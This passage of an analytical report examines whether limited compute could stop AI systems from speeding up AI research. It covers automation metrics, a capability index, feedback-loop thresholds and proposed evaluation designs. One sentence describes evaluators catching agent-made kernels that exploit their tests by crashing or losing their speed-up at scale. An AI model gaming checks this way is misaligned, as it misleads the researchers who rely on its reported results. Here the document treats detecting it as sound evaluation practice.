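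The fall in the number of these experiments is less certain than the Forethought note suggests. In the discussion of the note, Davidson guesses that the number a laboratory can run fell a little over the decade, but he is not confident and allows that it may have stayed level. One commenter points out that a laboratory whose spending per model rises from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its training compute for 500 experiments, each 0.1% of the size of its frontier run. The worldwide number could fall even if each leading laboratory ran as many as before.

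The trend may also have reversed recently. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's smaller training run left OpenAI with more compute relative to the size of its runs. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If experiments keep the same share of compute and the largest run grows more slowly than total compute, near-frontier experiments will become more common.

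Even if experiments near frontier size did become rarer, progress needn't have slowed, because research labour grew at the same time. Davidson guesses that it grew about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. If *r* is −0.4, labour and experiments have equal weights today, and the number of experiments has halved, total research effort would still have risen about 3.4-fold.

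Whether that is enough for steady progress depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. If software efficiency triples every year, it rises 59,000-fold in a decade. Without any loss from duplicated work, a 3.4-fold increase in effort can sustain this only if φ is about 0.89, meaning that ideas get harder to find quite slowly. But some of the measured progress came from old discoveries that became more valuable in larger runs, so the rate due to new discoveries may be lower. At 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would rise only 58-fold in a decade, and the required φ would be about 0.70.

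Davidson's argument therefore counts strongly against perfect complementarity but less strongly against moderate complementarity. If σ were zero and experiments had been the scarce input all along, halving their number would have halved research effort, and progress could have stayed steady only if ideas had become easier to find. With a σ of about 0.7, progress could have stayed steady despite fewer experiments.

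Another argument, which Davidson considers the strongest against the near-frontier version, involves a hypothetical company with all of OpenAI's resources, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. If labour and near-frontier experiments were strong complements, this company would have little use for more compute, because its staff couldn't keep up with the experiments it could already run. Davidson thinks more compute would still help, for example through automated searches for better model designs. But he concedes in the Forethought discussion that a defender of the near-frontier version could accept the odd conclusion that the company would have little use for more compute.

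### Ways to improve AI without large runs

Forethought's note also objects to the production formula itself, because there are several ways to improve AI and a laboratory needs only one to work. The laboratory might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, improve the software around a model, or have models generate data for their successors. A shortage of compute would therefore prevent an intelligence explosion only if it limited all of these.

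If four routes each had a 70% chance of being limited by compute, and these chances were independent, the chance that all four were limited would be only 24%. But they probably aren't independent. For example, if small experiments were misleading, better experimental design might not help much either. A single route that wasn't limited by compute would also have to produce enough progress on its own, and improvements to one part of the software can quickly run out.

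In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one way to make progress without large training runs. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the harness of a research agent without changing the language model inside it. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposes a change to the harness code. The system then runs the new version with Gemini 3 Flash on a set of machine-learning, algorithm-design and harness-design tasks, and keeps the change only if the average score on hidden data improves. Every version has the same budget per task, which covers its tokens and the cost of running its solutions.

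In eight days, the system tried 99 changes and kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four changes. The final agent balanced several strategies, while the original had always built on its best solution so far. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

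The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the changes.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Human-developed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, algorithm contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, one forecasting task | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

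The final agent clearly beat the human-developed one on ALE-Bench. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench were small enough to be noise. The weather result comes from a single task with three attempts per agent.

Researchers can test changes to a harness directly on the finished model, so they don't have to extrapolate from a small model to a large one. They still need to know whether an improvement found with one model also helps another. Srikanth and colleagues compared the original and final agents using Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with a budget of $20 per attempt. On ALE-Bench, the final agent did better with all three. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 1,858, more than the original agent did with the stronger Claude Fable 5 (1,796). However, 48 of the original agent's attempts ended early because its prompts grew too long for the model, so part of the gain came from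 fixing that defect.

The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench. With Claude Fable 5, the strongest model on that benchmark, the final agent scored within one standard error of the original. A better harness may add less when the model already does a task well, but one benchmark is too little evidence for a general rule.

For this route to produce an explosion, improved agents would also have to be better at making further improvements. The researchers tested this in three runs where the version from step 47 proposed changes and three where the human-developed agent did. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782, and the runs varied too much to show whether either agent was better. More runs would have been too expensive.

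Even without large training runs, the work still needed compute. Testing each new version cost more than proposing it, and Srikanth and colleagues conclude that automating this work shifts part of the bottleneck from expert engineering to compute.

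## What has happened to AI progress as AI does more of the research

AI systems already do much of the daily research work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a large effect on the pace of AI progress might be visible by now. Both companies report steep rises in their models' research skills and in how much staff use the models, but the main outside index of AI capabilities has risen much more steadily.

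### A training program made 52 times as fast

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported on a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The article doesn't give the size of the small model or the hardware used.

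In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Such multiples can make an improvement seem larger than it is. If the original program takes 100 minutes, a threefold speed-up cuts that to 33 minutes and a 52-fold speed-up cuts it to two, so the older model had already saved two-thirds of the time. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved and doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative.

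Code that people have already improved leaves much less room for further speed-ups. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. As of April 2026, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents. In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A fourfold speed-up takes about 140 successive gains of 1%, which would cost around $350,000 at that rate. On Anthropic's starting code, a skilled researcher gets the same fourfold speed-up in a day or less.

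### How much of the research AI does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative, partly because its records miss some of Claude's code. The figure does seem conservative. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written 20% of that code, each would have written 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe because engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work.

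In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which rates work from AL0, done without AI, to AL5, done by AI without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

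The index comes from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI systems to assess AI-generated work is risky. The index measures only who does the work, not how much the work improves the next model.

The share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, according to the company's July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. It gives neither the starting share nor the final one, but the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. A rise from 0.02% to 2% would hardly affect the compute left for experiments, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would take half of all research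 compute.

| Measure | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on the training-code task | 3-fold to 52-fold, May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits to over 80%, early 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Anthropic, with AI raters |
| Share of research compute used for coding inference | 100-fold rise in six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
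| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 to 16 points a year since 2024 | Epoch AI, independently |

### A steady capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates that this score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the period. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, only slightly faster.

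Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes a faster trend began in early 2024. That was about a year before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, so AI-written code is an unlikely cause. Since then, Claude has taken over most of Anthropic's coding, but the index has kept to roughly the same trend. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

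Progress on some other measures has sped up. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, up from a rate of once every seven months. But Anthropic's examples don't show a further acceleration as coding agents spread. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

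METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled is better evidence of acceleration. But Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, and the company's own April estimate of the speed-up from AI assistance was less than twofold.

The index has a similar problem, because it doesn't separate better algorithms from larger training runs. In Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it adds about 7 points a year. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the long run, which adds another 9 to 10. The total of 16 to 18 points a year is slightly more than the index has gained, so the observed pace requires no acceleration from AI research agents.

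However, nobody outside the laboratories knows how fast training compute has grown since 2024, and GPT-5 was trained with less than GPT-4.5. If training compute had stopped growing, algorithms would have had to become about ten times as efficient each year for the index to rise 15 points a year. Algorithmic progress could therefore have doubled in speed while the index rose at the same steady rate.

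### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the index to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This can happen before AI automates research completely, and full automation doesn't guarantee it.

The calculation follows a loop in which research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

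return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

They estimate the capability gain from the relation between ECI scores and training compute. ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows about 2.7-fold (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm). They assume that the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency also raises ECI by 6.5 points.

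The remaining number is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the index. The product exceeds 1 only if this increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Nobody has measured this gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume AI gave no benefit at the start of that period, since studies at the time had not clearly found one. For the end, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To average 15% per point, staff productivity would need to have risen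 roughly tenfold.

At 9%, each round of the feedback loop adds less than the one before. Suppose researchers make algorithms 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.6 points to the index. Further improvements are then harder to find, so research effort must also rise by 10% to keep progress at the same pace. The more capable AI raises effort by only about 5.5%, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

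Cunningham and colleagues think the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and recent evidence suggests that the help researchers get from each added point of AI capability is still rising. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't under way but don't rule one out in the near future.

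### How much the estimate can move

Plausible changes to the assumptions can put the estimate on either side of the threshold.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Staff are 2.5 times as productive, not four times | 15% | 6% |
| Labour makes up only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
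| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that covers all stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues list it but use an older estimate of threefold growth, which covers only pretraining. If tenfold is right and research effort still triples each year, the loop may already be strong enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests that research effort has probably grown faster since coding agents arrived, which would raise the threshold again.

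The fourfold gain is probably too high. Anthropic got it from a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026 and expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The 2.5-fold alternative is Kwa's central estimate. Another problem is that the calculation combines the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview with the 16 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.8 on several coding tests in the benchmark results OpenAI published with GPT-5.6. If it also has the higher ECI score, the gain per point is lower than 9%.

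The fourth row matters most for research limited by compute. Making staff more productive raises only the labour part of research effort, not the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. The 9% estimate is therefore generous to the case for acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues partly acknowledge.

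The last row points the other way. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and Anthropic's code output rose much more steeply in 2026 than in 2025. If most of the productivity gain came from the latest models, each additional point may now raise productivity by far more than the average.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain from spending. Estimates from 2023 imply that one index point makes a given amount of inference compute worth about 15% to 30% more as AI labour. The gain in total research effort then depends on AI labour's share of research spending. If the increase per point is 30%, AI labour must account for at least half of all research spending to meet the condition, and if it is 15%, even a share of 100% would fall just short. OpenAI's figure shows this share growing quickly, but without its current level we can't tell how far it is from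 half. The 2023 estimates may also be out of date.

All these versions assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale, contrary to the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, improving *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and any further improvement in *A* adds nothing.

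But laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as many university researchers already do. Progress at fixed compute could then be faster than past results suggest, and skill on small-compute tasks would become more valuable.

The calculation also leaves out two effects that would strengthen the loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. AI can also make models less expensive to run, so the same chips support more AI researchers.

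### Why steep gains might not show up

Diminishing returns explain part of the contrast between the training-code task and the capability index. When METR had an agent work on the NanoGPT speedrun, it found some improvements at little cost, but its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. The budget covered both model use and GPU time, so the agent is unlikely to have stalled for lack of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where agents quickly take those within reach and then find few more.

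The cost curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. On OpenAI's own NanoGPT test, GPT-5.5 scored 2.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.7%. But the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%, so the test may be noisy or measure something other than general ability.

People may also hold research back by choosing its direction and checking its results. To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had chosen a poor next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a poor choice, but it would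 also replace many good choices with worse ones if it made every decision.

OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of its agents' output is high-level planning, but this is weak evidence because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents failed with plenty of their budget left, which is better evidence that judgment is a separate problem from scarce compute.

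Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it lacks good judgment, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would only set the direction, and each person could direct far more work. But the company has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff have more new ideas than they can pursue. Incremental research also depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run, so automating it could worsen the shortage of compute.

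The evidence that experiment compute is already scarce is indirect. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers increased the allocation to other models enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A laboratory short of ideas or staff would probably have left more of those GPUs idle. But the episode doesn't show how useful the replacement runs were, or therefore how much progress more chips would bring.

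An Anthropic experiment shows why even very successful agents might still need larger runs. The company asked agents to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. We can't tell from a single case how common this problem is.

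Some gains may also not show up in an index of the best scores. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, working on its own, made several improvements to how efficiently models run. On another combined benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9 against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5, at roughly half the estimated cost. A measure of the highest score would show no progress, even though halving the cost can free chips for research.

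Faster progress in algorithms could be hard to see at first. If threefold yearly progress adds 7 points a year, speeding it up by half for six months adds less than 2 extra points, not much more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Training runs also take a long time, so a model released in September contains little of the summer's research. This delay can explain why the rise in AI-led work between February and August 2026 has not visibly affected the index. It is less able to explain why AI-written code has had no visible effect, because that was already spreading in 2025. If delay is the main reason, the index should start rising faster as laboratories release models built with the research of mid-2026, but if compute or judgment is the limit, the trend should stay roughly the same even as AI leads more of the work.

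## Tests that would say more about compute-limited research

An index of AI capabilities can't show whether small experiments are enough for frontier research, because too many things can raise it. More direct tests could check whether results from an agent's small runs hold in larger ones, or measure how far research labour can replace experiment compute.

### Shrinking a task without changing the ranking

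When an MLS-Bench task would take too much compute at its original size, Lyu and colleagues shrink it as little as they can. To guard against misleading results, they require the smaller version to reproduce the published ranking of the known methods.

The rule removes tasks whose small versions are already known to give misleading results. If C came first in the small version, an agent could score well by copying C, even though C does worse at the original size. Lyu and colleagues also require each known method, once rewritten for the benchmark, to match its published performance. This prevents a programming error from looking like a real difference between methods.

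However, a task may include only three known methods. If results at the smaller size were unrelated to the published ones, the three methods would still match the published order one time in six. An evaluator who tried four such sizes independently would have a 52% chance of finding at least one that matched.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that new methods will be ranked correctly. The known methods may all scale similarly, while a new method's advantage shrinks as models grow. An agent also tries many changes on the small task and keeps those that score best, which favours changes that suit that task in particular. The published ranking also comes from a limited scale, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that results at a larger scale can always overturn a conclusion drawn at a smaller one.

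### Predicting the results of hidden runs

Evaluators have to train a larger model to find out whether an agent's new result holds at a larger size. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days, and the agent found 20 changes that improved training time. He then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. So at least some of the changes carried over, but testing them together doesn't show which ones.

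A more informative test would ask the agent for a prediction first. As an illustration, suppose an agent gets 10²⁰ FLOP to rank five pretraining methods. The evaluators have used each method to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, and they keep the results hidden. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, each of these checks takes

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

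On an H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, each check takes 750 hours. All five take about 3,750 H100-hours and cost $7,500 at $2 per hour, roughly five times the cost of running every task in MLS-Bench.

The agent's budget equals 69 hours on one H100, and a single check would take 11 times that. The agent could train models with 100, 200 and 300 million parameters for each method, at 20 tokens per parameter, and have enough left to repeat the smallest run 13 times. Or it could drop the two worst methods after the second size and train a 440-million-parameter model with each of the other three. The test therefore measures both how well the agent extrapolates and how well it chooses experiments. Agents chose poorly when Lyu and colleagues let them divide a budget between model sizes.

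The test should give human experts and a simple fixed rule the same budget as the agents. If none of them can predict the ranking, the small runs probably don't contain enough information. If the experts can predict it but the agents can't, the problem is the agents' judgment.

Evaluators can reuse the five hidden results for every agent, so each further attempt costs about $140 in GPU time, plus the agent's tokens. A test of newly invented methods would cost more because each method needs its own check. Checking 60 of them would take 45,000 H100-hours, or $90,000, so evaluators might check only a random sample.

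### Scoring the ranking and the size of the gain

A simple score for the ranking is decision accuracy, the share of pairs that the agent puts in the right order. Five methods form ten pairs, so if the true order is A, B, C, D, E and the agent answers A, C, B, E, D, it gets eight of the ten right and scores 0.8. *DataDecide* notes that this measure is nearly the same as Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing rankings. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.6 here.

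One set of five methods isn't enough, since a random order gets at least eight of the ten pairs right about 12% of the time. The checks for ten sets would take 37,500 H100-hours, or $75,000.

Tests should also require agents to beat a simple baseline. In *DataDecide*, ranking datasets by the results of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods tested gave more accurate decisions for the same compute. An agent that scores 80% on a similar problem may therefore have done no better than the baseline.

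Chance differences between the hidden runs can also make a correct prediction look wrong. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests that rankings are more likely to change between sizes when scores are close together or the evaluation is noisy. In *DataDecide*, scores from repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks for some data collections. Evaluators could train each check model three times and leave out pairs whose scores are still too close to rank. The extra training would raise the cost of the illustration to $22,500.

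Laboratories also need to know how large a gain will be, so the agent should predict each method's loss in the hidden run. The usual measure, percentage error in the predicted loss, can hide a large error in the predicted gain. Suppose the standard method has a loss of 2.60 and a new one has a loss of 2.55, but the agent predicts 2.52 for the new one. The prediction is only 1.2% off, but it overstates the gain by 60% (0.08 instead of 0.05). Evaluators should therefore score the predicted gap between methods as well as the predicted losses.

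The agent could also give a range that it expects to contain the true result 90% of the time, and evaluators could count how often it does over many predictions. This matters because the standard ranges for scaling laws can be too narrow. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found in a simulation that these ranges contain the true result less often than they should at compute levels beyond those of the runs used to fit the law.

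People have already made good predictions of this kind. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the Marin team, which develops open language models, registered in advance a forecast of a 25-billion-parameter model's final loss. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and was within 0.2% of the result. This is encouraging evidence about extrapolation, but it concerns one training recipe. Ranking several recipes is harder when their final losses differ by little more than the forecast error.

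### Buying the results of past experiments

Evaluators can avoid most of the cost by using experiments that somebody has already run. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks built from public training records. The agent sees a list of experiments and how much each counts against its budget, usually the FLOP the experiment took. It selects which results to see, fits an equation to them and predicts the results of larger runs that it can't select. The evaluator pays only for the agent's inference, even when the selected experiments originally took 10²⁰ FLOP in total.

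The researchers tested eight agents, once with all the results supplied and once when the agents had to choose which results to buy. They scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average of the hidden results. The agents' median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75 with all the results supplied, but fell to between 0.24 and 0.57 when they had to choose. The share of runs that scored zero or less, or produced no score, rose from 11% to 32%.

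Runs that bought every result did about as well as runs that got them free, so the buying process itself didn't cause the decline. Agents favoured inexpensive experiments, and some never saw the conditions they needed for the prediction. But low spending wasn't always a mistake, since Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score and typically spent only 4% of the cost of all the experiments. The four best agents, with far less data, did better than a standard equation fitted to all the results, which scored 0.455.

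Agents that were good at fitting an equation to complete data were not reliably good at choosing which experiments to run. A benchmark that supplies all the results would therefore fail to test much of the skill needed when compute is scarce.

The size of the decline is harder to interpret. The instructions set no spending limit and no value for accuracy, so some agents may have saved money that a laboratory would have spent. The researchers also kept only tasks on which the standard equation did poorly. An agent can buy only experiments that people thought of and recorded, so this design can't test whether the agent would have invented a better one.

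A related check is to test an improvement inside the larger system where it has to work. Srikanth and colleagues took kernels that an agent had made faster in isolation and put them into real training programs. They counted a kernel as exploiting its test if it crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. This catches some false improvements without a frontier training run.

### Giving researchers more labour or more compute

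Measuring how far labour can replace compute requires changing one while holding the other fixed, which none of these checks does. *TasteVal* comes close on a single GPU. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. Each attempt has 40 H100-hours. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

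Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay. The result is much better than earlier tests of agents' choices would suggest, but these tasks had fast, reliable scoring. When the researchers withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another on one GPU, and may differ for many parallel runs on a cluster.

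Evaluators could extend this design by varying GPU-hours and tokens separately. *TasteVal* has already varied the amount of reasoning, and Meng and colleagues varied the experiment budget in *RSIGym*. A study that randomly varied both could show how much additional reasoning makes up for halving the GPU-hours.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar experiment in which laboratories would give their teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the price data behind *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which is that growing companies expand several inputs at once. An earlier proposal was to randomise researchers' compute budgets and measure how much they innovate, and to run scaling studies of whether methods from small runs also work in large ones. No laboratory appears to have published a randomised trial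 of this kind.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such a trial as expensive. For illustration, suppose a laboratory has 40 teams with 100 GPUs each and doubles the compute of a random half for 90 days. The extra compute would be 4.3 million GPU-hours, or about $8.6 million, slightly more than one experiment at 1% of the size of Grok 4's training run. A large laboratory could afford this, but it would have trouble hiring enough good researchers to double the teams' staff for 90 days instead. It would also need a common measure of progress for teams that work on different problems.

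Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. The production formula from the economic debate shows another advantage of AI labour. The table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's pace, when compute is fixed and labour and compute have equal weights.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
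| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |

With twice the labour, the results are so close that a trial would need very precise measurements to tell them apart. The differences are much larger with ten or 100 times as much AI labour, which a laboratory could give to some teams. But such a trial would measure how well today's agents replace compute, and better researchers might replace more of it.

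The least expensive proposal is a survey in which Cunningham and colleagues would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. The first two answers would show which input managers consider scarcer. For example, if σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.7, doubling compute multiplies the rate of progress by 1.62, and doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by only 1.23. The third answer would show whether a laboratory twice the size gets twice as much done.

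The survey would reveal little about σ, however, because no manager can tell a 1.38-fold gain from a 1.41-fold one. Questions about 100 times the labour would distinguish better between values of σ, but managers have no experience with such an increase. They may also exaggerate the value of compute if they compete with other teams for it.

### Publishing how laboratories use compute

Laboratories could provide some of the missing evidence without running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on experiment compute and on inference for research, by area and over time. Almost no data on inference for research is public. The request also covers total R&D spending, the training compute of models since 2024, and separate counts of researchers and engineers.

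These figures would help estimate the weights on labour and compute, and would replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. A laboratory would also have to publish the sizes of its experiments to show whether it relies on many small runs or a few large ones.

Companies may refuse to publish figures that could help competitors. Proportions and growth rates reveal less than absolute amounts or descriptions of methods, and Cunningham and colleagues chose measures they think companies could feasibly share. Even so, a company that released only figures favourable to its own view of AI progress could mislead more than one that released nothing.

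### Contamination, short trials and the remaining distance

Agents might also do well on a hidden-run test by remembering the answer. If the five methods are well known, a model may have read which is best and need no experiments. MLS-Bench turns off web search and includes the strongest known methods that could be reproduced, so recalling one is unlikely to be enough to win. *TasteVal* keeps its tasks private, and Kirgis and colleagues used research questions from papers that were not yet public. Their approach allows more open-ended work, but it relies on a few expert judgments, and there is no objective right answer.

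Secret tasks are harder for other researchers to check, and once the results become public, evaluators need new tasks. In the illustration, replacing the five hidden runs would cost another $7,500.

Short trials inside laboratories could underestimate or overestimate how well AI labour substitutes for compute. A team that suddenly gets ten times as much AI labour may spend the first weeks learning how to use it, so a 90-day trial could make labour look like a worse substitute than it would be after the team had reorganised. The trial could also make labour look like a better substitute than it is, if the additional labour quickly found a few easy savings and then ran out of them. Longer trials would help, but agents change so fast that the models tested might be outdated by the time the results came in.

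Scale is the largest remaining problem for outside evaluators. The table compares possible check runs with Grok 4's training run, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

| Check run | H100-hours | Cost | Grok 4's training compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 750 | $1,500 | 460,000 |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 8,300 | $17,000 | 42,000 |
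| The largest Delphi run | 69,000 | $140,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% of Grok 4's training run | 3.5 million | $7 million | 100 |

Evaluators could check the same predictions at the first three sizes and see how quickly accuracy falls. If agents ranked 90% of pairs correctly at 3 billion parameters but only 60% at 25 billion, small runs would probably be a poor guide to frontier training. If accuracy stayed at 90%, the case for small experiments would be much stronger, although accuracy could still fall over the remaining factor of 5,000.

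Five checks at 1% of Grok 4's size would cost about $35 million, which few organisations outside the leading laboratories could afford. Those laboratories may not need to run the checks, because they have already moved many ideas from small experiments to large ones. They could report how many of those ideas still helped at the larger scale, by how much, and how large the first experiments were.
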